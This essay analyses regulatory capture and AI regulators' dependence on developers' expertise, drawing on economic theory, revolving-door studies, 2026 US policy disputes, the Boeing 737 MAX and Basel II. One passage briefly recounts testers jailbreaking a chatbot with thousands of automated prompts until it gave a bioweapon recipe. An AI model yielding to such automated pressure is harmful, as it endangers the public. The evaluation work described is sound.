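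Groups other than the regulated companies also have a motive to capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry. Any of them might try to steer such a regulator towards protecting their own work. This fits Stigler's theory, which applies to any group that can organize.

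### What an inspector's silence is worth

Stigler's theory explains how an industry might get a favorable law. It explains less about how an inspector who has found something bad decides whether to report it. Laffont and Tirole (1988) modeled that decision in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*.

One model of regulatory capture has three parties: Congress, a regulatory agency and a company. The company knows how cheaply it can operate, but Congress does not. The agency sometimes obtains proof of this, which it can hide but not forge. If the agency hides the proof, Congress gives the company more generous terms than it needs, and the company keeps the difference. The company therefore has an incentive to share some of that money with the agency in return for silence.

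Let R be the amount the company gains if the inspector hides the finding. Let L be the rate at which transfers lose value, so that the company must spend 1 + L dollars to give the inspector a benefit worth one dollar. The loss arises because bribery is illegal, and companies have to use clumsier favors or take costly precautions. The company will spend at most R, so the best offer it can make is worth R/(1 + L) to the inspector. Congress can outbid the company by paying the inspector for reporting the finding, provided that

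reward > R/(1 + L).

If R is 100 and L is 1, the company has to spend two dollars to deliver one, so its best offer is worth 50 to the inspector. The inspector does better to report only if the reward for reporting exceeds 50. The reward would have to exceed 100 if transfers lost nothing (L = 0), but only 25 if L were 3.

Congress can therefore raise the reward, make transfers harder, or reduce what the company gains from silence. The journal version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), emphasizes the last option. When Congress worries about capture, it should reduce interest groups' stakes in regulation, for example by letting a company keep less of what it saves by cutting costs. The company then has less to hide but also less reason to be efficient, so in this model preventing capture reduces efficiency even if nobody ever offers a bribe.

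The same arithmetic applies to an AI inspector, whose finding would be about danger rather than operating costs. Suppose a bad test result would delay a new model and cost its developer $200 million. With L at 1, the inspector's reward would have to exceed $100 million, which no government will pay. Conscience and fear of prison can partly replace the reward, and most inspectors probably need no payment to be honest, but relying on one person would still be unwise. If two inspectors independently hold the same finding, the company must silence both. In the example with R at 100 and L at 1, a reward above 25 for each would then be enough.

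L depends heavily on how the company pays. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show why a company may prefer promising a future job to paying a bribe. Unlike a bribe, which has to stay hidden, a hire is public, so officials still in the agency can see that the company rewards leniency. The new employee also does useful work. If that work were worth 50 cents for every extra dollar of pay, L would be −0.5, and the inspector's reward in the example would have to exceed 200. AI developers and government testing centers recruit from the same few specialists, so job offers are likely to be the cheapest way for a developer to influence a tester.

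De Chiara and Schwarz find that making officials' freedom to take industry jobs depend on what they reported is usually more efficient than banning such moves outright. An agency might, for instance, apply a waiting period only to officials who had cleared the company.

### Too much information and shared assumptions

A company can also influence a regulator without offering anybody anything. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described one way in her 2010 article *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important one. There is no limit on how much a commenter can send, so companies have good reason to submit thousands of pages of technical detail. The agency spends its time answering them, and consumer groups that cannot afford experts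 to read the material drop out. In the end, only the industry and a few officials understand the rule, and the industry has shaped most of its details.

Wagner's kind of capture is difficult to establish on Carpenter and Moss's standard, because every page of these submissions may be true, and a company that sends everything may be trying to overwhelm the agency or may just have cautious lawyers. AI developers publish increasingly long reports on their models, as critics had asked them to. A testing institute with fifty specialists can make use of a long report, but a state office with two may get almost nothing from it.

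James Kwak, also a law professor, wrote about cultural capture in a chapter on the financial crisis for Carpenter and Moss's 2014 book. He argued that regulators can come to share an industry's views through identity, status and relationships. They favor people they regard as members of their own group, people they look up to, and people they know. Before the crisis, many financial regulators believed that sophisticated banks could manage their own risks. They accepted this without bribes because the bankers who told them so were rich, clever and often their former colleagues.

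Cultural capture is probably the mechanism closest to the entanglement an AI evaluator would experience. It is also the hardest to prove, because an official who agrees with the industry may have concluded from the evidence that the industry was right. An agency that treated every agreement as a sign of capture would reward officials for hostility to the industry instead of accuracy.

### Whether the revolving door makes officials lenient

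If closeness weakens enforcement, it should do so among officials who later work for the industry, a pattern known as the revolving door. Researchers can measure this kind of closeness better than most others because job changes leave records. Three well-known American studies reached different results.

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the patent office. In a 2018 working paper, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. Examiners were also more lenient toward other firms that might plausibly have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions. If the future employers had filed better applications, their patents would probably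 have been cited more often.

In a 2015 article, Ed deHaan and three co-authors traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the agency recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the agency named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher than the others, though there were some signs of leniency among those based in Washington. The researchers' explanation is that law firms want to hire people who have shown they can win.

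A 2014 study of banking by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large collection of published CVs to track moves between regulators and private employers, and compared these moves with enforcement in each state. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, more should have left when it was light. The researchers think banks pay for knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when regulators are enforcing them. That could still give regulators a reason to make rules complicated. The study also relates total job moves to total enforcement, so it cannot rule out favors by particular examiners.

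The studies may disagree because they cover different jobs, and what future employers can see and would want differs between them. A patent examiner pleases a firm by granting its application, and hardly anyone else will look closely at the decision. A regulator's trial lawyer who goes easy on a defendant looks weak to the law firms that might later hire them.

An AI evaluator could be in either position. Publishing an unexpected way around a model's safeguards shows a skill that every developer wants to hire, while an evaluator who leaves a worrying result out of a confidential report pleases one developer without anyone else finding out. By this reasoning, the American testing center took a risk with its staff's incentives when it stopped publishing assessments, even if all its evaluators are honest. This extrapolates from the data, since none of the three studies involved AI or people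 working inside the companies they judged.

The claim that close ties to industry weaken regulators' checks therefore holds for patent examiners but looks doubtful for SEC lawyers. It is better to treat this as a risk that depends on the job than as a general rule.

### Evidence from AI policy

There are reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI, though there is less direct evidence of it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few firms, and companies' much greater knowledge, which can leave a regulator dependent on the industry it oversees.

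Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, reported 17 interviews with AI policy experts from January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and a philanthropic foundation, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers counted how many interviews identified each channel of industry influence:

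| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which mattered most, so the counts partly reflect the list. The counts also measure what the experts believed, which may differ from what the companies did.

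Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. Most feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none, whereas public discussion at the time mostly concerned large developers asking for heavy regulation to keep out competitors. Some experts pointed to attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by broadening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced.

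Those attempts show how demanding Carpenter and Moss's standard is. The companies acted, and they plainly intended to narrow the law, but an accuser would still have to show that the lobbying changed the result and that a narrower law was worse for the public. Many people who have no shares in an AI company think open-source models deserve an exemption.

The interviews are also nearly three years old. They took place before California, New York and Illinois had passed any of their current frontier AI laws, and the experts' comments on capture were mostly about rules that did not exist yet.

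Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, and call on policymakers to treat the capture of AI regulation as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences and exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

Of the 100 articles studied, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage of three international AI summits and the EU AI Act negotiations. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. People who collect articles because they worry about capture tend to choose striking cases, so the Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage.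 Even in the Reuters set, 64 of the 75 articles contained at least one mechanism of capture.

The study's count includes more than capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The second most common category, after attempts to shape public debate, was evasion of the law, which includes breaking privacy, copyright, antitrust and labor laws. A company can break a privacy law without influencing the regulator. Two people read each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, their choices did not overlap. They reasonably settled the differences by discussion, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team might have produced quite different totals.

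Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify what causes it. Their study is more useful as a catalog of things to investigate. It includes ten revolving-door cases (six American, three British and one French), and in four of them an official still owned part of a company while in office. Those four cases deserve more attention than the total of 249, because outsiders can check an official's shareholding.

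### Sacks's charge against Amodei's plan

The word "capture" now often comes up in American arguments about AI law. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has used it against Anthropic for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

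He repeated the charge on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law to slow down the most advanced AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarizes:

- Developers would have to assess risks before training and internal use as well as before release.
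- Government agencies or authorized outsiders would test and audit models, with power to block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company, would have access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor.
- Regulators could block the training or use of models above certain levels of ability if their safeguards had not kept up.

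Sacks called this obvious regulatory capture, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. He wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

His point about fixed costs is sound, and Peltzman's examples support it. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while a startup with $20 million pays 50%. But a law can exempt the startup. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Congress kept thresholds like these, a business that adapts a small model for its own use would pay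 nothing.

The charge is more persuasive when it concerns large competitors. Townhall's column identifies Meta as the company most exposed, because Meta gives away open models that trail the best closed ones by about four months. Meta can afford auditors, but a rule that blocks models without strong safeguards could hurt it, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Anthropic would benefit from such a rule. However, removable safeguards are also a safety problem, and AI safety advocates were warning about them long before Amodei published his plan, which weakens Sacks's case.

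Sacks made a different objection in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the industry and could slow down whenever they liked, without a law or permission to "form a cartel". If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length. Sacks also denied that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is independent of Anthropic.

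The cartel argument fits Stigler's theory well. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow production usually break antitrust law, so an industry that wanted to slow down would need the government to arrange it. Amodei had written that government involvement in talks about pacing would help "for antitrust reasons". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* concludes that the result would be a cartel that benefits Anthropic at the expense of newer companies.

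Amodei answers that voluntary restraint cannot bind companies that refuse to take part, so only a law can cover everyone. Anthropic has also done a little of what Sacks asked for. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on the abilities of the next. By Sacks's test, these steps should count in Anthropic's favor, though six weeks is not a large sacrifice for the leading company.

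Some critics would prefer liability, which Townhall's column calls the fairer burden because it grows with the harm a product does. Liability would avoid most of the fixed costs. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for the worst cases that these laws are meant to prevent.

Whether Amodei is sincere gets a lot of attention in this argument. Albergotti, who has covered the industry for years, thinks that he and Clark mean what they say about the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic had been accused of capture before for supporting regulation. Sincerity would count against the kind of intent that Carpenter and Moss describe, but it wouldn't make the plan good. People easily believe in rules that suit them, as Kwak's bankers did. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026),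 who wants AI regulation, grants that Amodei may be sincere but still objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is currently winning.

The disagreement is largely about how dangerous AI is, which evidence about who profits cannot settle. Sacks told CBS News in September that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". If he is right, the plan would impose large costs and weaken competition for little benefit, which would be a shift away from the public interest. If Amodei is right, the plan would greatly benefit the public, and an advantage for Anthropic would be an acceptable side effect, like the advantage large drug companies get when the government requires drug trials.

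By Carpenter and Moss's standard, no capture has occurred yet, because Congress has not passed the plan. Sacks could at most be describing an attempt. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is still going on, and that companies sometimes accuse others of capture out of self-interest.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Six weeks before the November plan, critics on the other side had accused Anthropic of seeking rules that were too weak. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been circulating privately to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill put the company's business interests above safety.

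The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department, review each developer regularly, and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. But evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

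Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it causing, in the near term, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. These thresholds closely resemble those in California's SB 53, where they define catastrophic risk and help determine what a company must assess and disclose, rather than when the government may stop a model. Under the draft, officials would have to show that the risk was near before anything on that scale had happened. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have recently disclosed caused deaths or damage on that scale.

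Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a ban might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

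The draft would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, as the rival FRONTIER Act would. The draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework on which the company based the bill, had said that federal law should override state law only in a "surgical" way.

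If Congress passed the draft unchanged, anyone accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture would have a stronger case than Sacks has. Anthropic circulated the text itself, and removing state powers in return for only a narrow federal power would be a fairly concrete shift towards the industry. Anthropic's intent would remain disputed. Hashim thinks the executive branch has treated the company badly and that it now wants protection. That motive is less sinister than crushing competitors, and it is understandable after the dispute with the Pentagon, but the protection would extend to every developer, including careless ones.

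Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. The draft has good provisions on companies' security, and it covers models that escape containment and the automation of AI research, both of which older proposals handle poorly.

In response to the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems. Amodei himself replied to Calvin in a long post, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in his newsletter, thezvi. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, then listed decisions that had lost the company money or political favor. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed, and that it had kept its Mythos-class models from general release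 between February and June 2026 while it improved safeguards against cyberattacks.

The November plan moved closer to the critics' position. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, it would let regulators block the training of a model as well as its release, and Amodei now opposes broad preemption of state law and describes his five principles as a minimum. Sacks called this stricter version capture.

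## Dependence on the developers' expertise

A regulator can fail even if nobody has tried to influence it, because it may lack the expertise to judge a developer's evidence. An official might own no technology shares, want no job in the industry and be willing to block a dangerous model. She asks a developer whether its newest model could help someone make a pathogen, and the engineers show her a test on which the model did badly. If she cannot tell whether the test was good, or whether the engineers tried hard to make the model succeed, she has little choice but to accept the result.

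The usual remedies for regulatory capture would not help an inspector who takes no gifts but lacks the expertise to find problems. A ban on gifts would not change her behavior, and a reward for reporting bad findings, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, would not enable her to make them. She needs knowledge, colleagues and access, but some ways of getting them, such as hiring the developer's former engineers, could make capture more likely.

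### What a regulator may lack

Governments may not know what to test, and Britain learned part of the answer from the companies it now tests. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the UK AI Security Institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. They seem to have been right, but an agency that knows only the dangers developers mention will not look for those the developers have missed or would rather not discuss.

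Drawing out a model's full abilities is a separate skill. The same article describes four of the institute's specialists asking a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a detailed recipe. An official who had stopped at the first refusal would have reported that the safeguards worked.

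Skilled testers may still lack access to the information they need. The British researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, and Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about how far AI is automating AI research stays inside the companies. The European Commission can compel developers to hand over documents. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 29, 2026, some of them about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

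Computing power is also scarce outside the industry. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, puts the privately owned share of the world's AI computing power at nearly 80%. But the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, budgeted computing for a fully equipped American testing center at only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so an agency without a large data center can still do useful evaluations, though it could not easily repeat a developer's training experiments.

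Finally, someone has to interpret the results. A model may fail a question because it lacks the ability or because the question was flawed, and the Institute for Progress points out that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to find out which. High scores can also mislead, because a model may have seen leaked test answers during training, as Christina Knight, a former adviser at the American institute, explains in the interview *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025).

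An agency can have some of these and lack others. For example, the Commission has legal access that the British institute does not, but the institute probably has more people with the expertise to use it.

### Boeing employees acting for the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new aircraft design, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing chose, paid and managed its employees who did this work, although they had a duty to represent the FAA while doing it.

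The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, and Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A fault in a single sensor could trigger it. On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

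The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation in which the committee collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They attributed the poor oversight to regulatory capture.

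Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports the committee's finding that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts. In those cases the agency already had the knowledge it needed, so hiring more engineers would not have solved the problem.

The failure over MCAS looks more like dependence. Boeing did not classify the software as critical to safety. According to a passage of the report quoted by Good Morning America, this drew attention away from MCAS as a new system and helped Boeing avoid closer FAA scrutiny. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this. Even a loyal official who relied on Boeing's description of the software would have missed the danger.

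Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as proof that the regulations were broken. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, told Congress that the system was "not broken", though he accepted that it could improve. He had a point, because American aviation had become much safer over the previous two decades while the FAA was delegating this kind of work. Two crashes of one model are strong evidence against the way the FAA supervised Boeing, but weaker evidence against delegation itself.

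Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system in December 2020. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and lets the agency fine managers who interfere with their work. An expert panel set up under the Act concluded in February 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation against these employees harder but still possible, for instance through decisions about pay. In 2019 the FAA took over from Boeing the job of signing off each new 737 MAX before delivery. It let Boeing resume part of this work in September 2025, with the two taking alternate weeks. In 2025 it also renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years.

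The new approval rule and the fines mainly protect the loyalty of Boeing's inspectors. The alternating weeks do more to reduce the FAA's dependence on Boeing, because FAA inspectors who regularly examine aircraft themselves can compare Boeing's findings with their own.

### Banks that calculated their own safety margins

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses. Regulators set a minimum amount of capital that banks must have. The first international Basel rules sorted loans into broad categories and set a flat requirement for each. A loan to a very safe company could therefore require as much capital as a loan to a risky one, which discouraged safe lending.

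The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank use its own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The bank then had to hold more capital against the loans its models rated as riskier. The reasoning was sensible, since banks know their borrowers far better than officials do. But many banks ended up with more than 100 models containing thousands of parameters, all of which supervisors had to approve and then monitor.

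*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used loan records from the German central bank to test whether banks' estimates of default risk were accurate. Supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. Suppose a manufacturer borrowed from two large banks, and its loan was already under the new rules at the first but in a portfolio awaiting approval at the second. Both banks estimated the chance that the manufacturer would default within a year, but only the first could reduce its capital requirement by giving a low estimate.

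For the same company in the same year, risk estimates that affected banks' capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. If one bank estimated a borrower's risk at the median of 0.38%, a bank with a reason to estimate lower would typically have put it at about 0.27% to 0.30%. The lower estimate reduced the capital required for the loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The low estimates were also wrong. Behn and colleagues calculated that, if the banks had used actual default rates, the capital required for these loans would have risen by €34.7 billion, or 76%, to roughly €80 billion. In an earlier version of the study, they put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

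Three further results make it unlikely that the gap was an honest mistake, although the recession during that period could have caused one. The banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests that they knew those loans were risky. Banks that were short of capital, and so had more to gain from understating risk, reported lower risks for the same borrowers. The mismatch between required capital and actual losses was also worse under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion.

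Risk managers did not necessarily falsify numbers. When a bank moved an existing borrower to the new rules, its estimate for that borrower did not change much. The estimates were worst for loans made in the year after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. The supervisors could not see enough from the outside, but they do not appear to have been careless, because they delayed approving each model until they were comfortable with it.

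The reform also favored large banks, which could afford the modeling. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed under the old rules. The study does not compare the benefit of this extra lending with the added danger, so it cannot show that the reform was bad overall.

An AI developer is in much the same position as those banks if its own test determines whether its safety framework requires expensive safeguards. California's SB 53 relies heavily on developers' knowledge. Bank supervisors had an advantage because enough borrowers default every year for researchers to check the banks' predictions, whereas nobody can wait for a series of AI catastrophes to find out whether developers' risk estimates were too low.

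Comparing two estimates for one borrower would still work as a method for checking AI models. A public agency could test the same model as its developer, record both results, and repeat this for the next twenty models. If the developer's figures were lower than the agency's nearly every time, the agency would have good evidence of bias without waiting for any harm. The agency would need its own testers, but it would not need to be as expert as the developer on every question.

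### Whether officials should avoid industry knowledge

Many people consider it efficient, and in any case unavoidable, to rely on industry. Developers discover new abilities first, hold the records and employ most of the people who understand them. An agency that worked everything out for itself would be slow and expensive, and it might test for outdated dangers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed that the laboratories help to design early tests. Cooperation can also help developers. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models at the British institute, told the New York Times that companies fix the weaknesses his team reports.

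This view is right about the knowledge, but regulators can use a company's knowledge without letting its own estimate decide whether it complies. In a related argument for simple rules, the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, cited by Behn and colleagues, showed in 2001 that a crude rule can do better than a sophisticated one if officials cannot enforce the sophisticated one properly. Later Basel rules took a step in this direction. A bank may still use its own models, but they cannot bring its total capital requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

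An AI law could also require minimum security measures for every model above a given size, whatever the developer's tests showed, and use the tests only to determine what else was needed. Developers would then bear unnecessary costs for some harmless models. That seems justified only where officials have no way to check the developer's figures.

### Staff, money and pay

The agencies are far smaller than the companies they test. Anthropic is a useful comparison because it disclosed its accounts in October, in filings for its planned stock market listing.

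| Organization | Staff | Money | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | roughly 30 | about $15 million in fiscal 2026 | ordinary federal scale ends at $195,200 |
| UK AI Security Institute | about 100 | about £66 million ($88 million) a year | £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical offers |
| EU AI Office | 145, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on compliance | part of the Commission's budget | EU civil-service scales |
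| Anthropic | 5,300 | $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 | salary and shares |

The American budget figure, from the Institute for Progress, combines the center's $10 million appropriation with half of a two-year loan. The staff figure is an estimate from Transformer, which reported in July that the British institute had more than three times as many people. The British budget figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*. In October, the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

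Anthropic's revenue was about $90 million a day in the first half of the year, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. It earned as much as CAISSI's yearly funding roughly every four hours, and as much as the British institute's in about a day. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Anthropic spends most of its money on computing to train and run models, which a tester does not have to do.

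The pay gap between regulators and AI developers is harder to close. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion in June. An equal split among 5,300 employees would give each about $18 million, although the real distribution is surely very uneven. Still, specialists at the British institute have turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

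Brussels is mainly short of people. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget. According to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article, enforcement will probably take more than 150 people, compared with about 35 now, and rigid pay scales are slowing hiring.

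People move between these organizations in both directions. The British institute has hired from OpenAI and Google. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, which he called an "expensive" choice. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Knight went to Scale AI, which sells training data and testing to developers. Such departures take knowledge away from agencies that have little to spare, though the revolving-door studies suggest that they need not make officials lenient.

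The choice of leaders shows how hard it is to get both expertise and distance from developers. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that Chris Fall, who came from government and succeeded the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns at the American center, resigned after three months. The EU's safety unit had no permanent head for about a year and a half. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, the Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a longtime official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. He is unlikely to be accused of loyalty to a former AI lab, but he will need other people's advice on technical questions.

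### What it would take to need the companies less

The most direct remedy is to pay specialists more. Britain adds a technical allowance to civil-service salaries. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* lists a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the highest level. The total, about $195,000, is almost exactly the top of the ordinary American civil-service pay scale, so pay probably does not explain why Britain has built a larger team than the United States. Steadier political support and a much bigger budget seem more important.

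American officials have some room to raise pay. The Institute for Progress says federal rules already allow special pay rates for senior scientists, and a Senate bill summarized by Congress.wiki (2026) would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035. Matching the developers' pay would be harder. An extra $500,000 a year for each of 50 specialists would cost $25 million. That is trivial for the federal government but more than CAISI's whole budget, and each specialist would earn more than the president.

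The total budget is easier to fix. The Institute for Progress estimates that a fully equipped center would cost $84 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to put the center into law, expects the eventual figure to be closer to $100 million, but his bill provides $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The article also reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers at a hearing that the center should recruit talented people for "tours of duty".

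Tours of duty and secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the government for a fixed period, bring in current knowledge without asking anyone to give up an industry career. But a person on loan from a developer expects to go back and may be tempted to favor it. A cooling-off period reduces that temptation by making officials wait before they join a company they have tested, but it also discourages people from coming. For a specialist who could earn $1 million a year, a one-year ban costs several times a government salary. A narrower rule would discourage fewer people. It could bar secondees from testing their own employer's models or, as De Chiara and Schwarz propose, impose the wait only on officials who cleared the company. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and other parts of government, who have less of a conflict of interest but whose knowledge may be less current.

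Public computing power would help most with models whose weights anyone can download, because an agency could run those on its own machines. The developer of a closed model would first have to hand over the weights. Few would do that willingly, and an agency that held the weights would become a target for thieves. Hatheway proposes a network of independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding. The institutes would produce more people able to check developers' claims, though these people would also need access to closed models.

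Agencies can hire outside experts by contract, which is quick and useful for rare skills. The Institute for Progress budgets 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants. But the best contractors may have ties to developers. Hatheway notes that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, receives computing credits from laboratories it works with. An agency also needs someone on its own staff who can tell good contract work from bad.

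AI systems could do some of the work. Knight describes using one company's model to attack another's, for example Gemini against Claude. A model could also read the hundreds of pages of reasoning that evaluators now read themselves. For an agency with 30 employees, this may be the only affordable way to test every important release thoroughly.

The strongest assistants, however, come from the companies under review. A developer that supplies one can change or withdraw it, and might learn from the agency's questions what the agency suspects. A model used to grade its own successor may also have the same blind spots. Britain is already accepting this kind of dependence in biosecurity. Its new initiative has £165 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The initiative is partly meant to identify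 biological risks from AI, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, so it may have to judge its suppliers' products.

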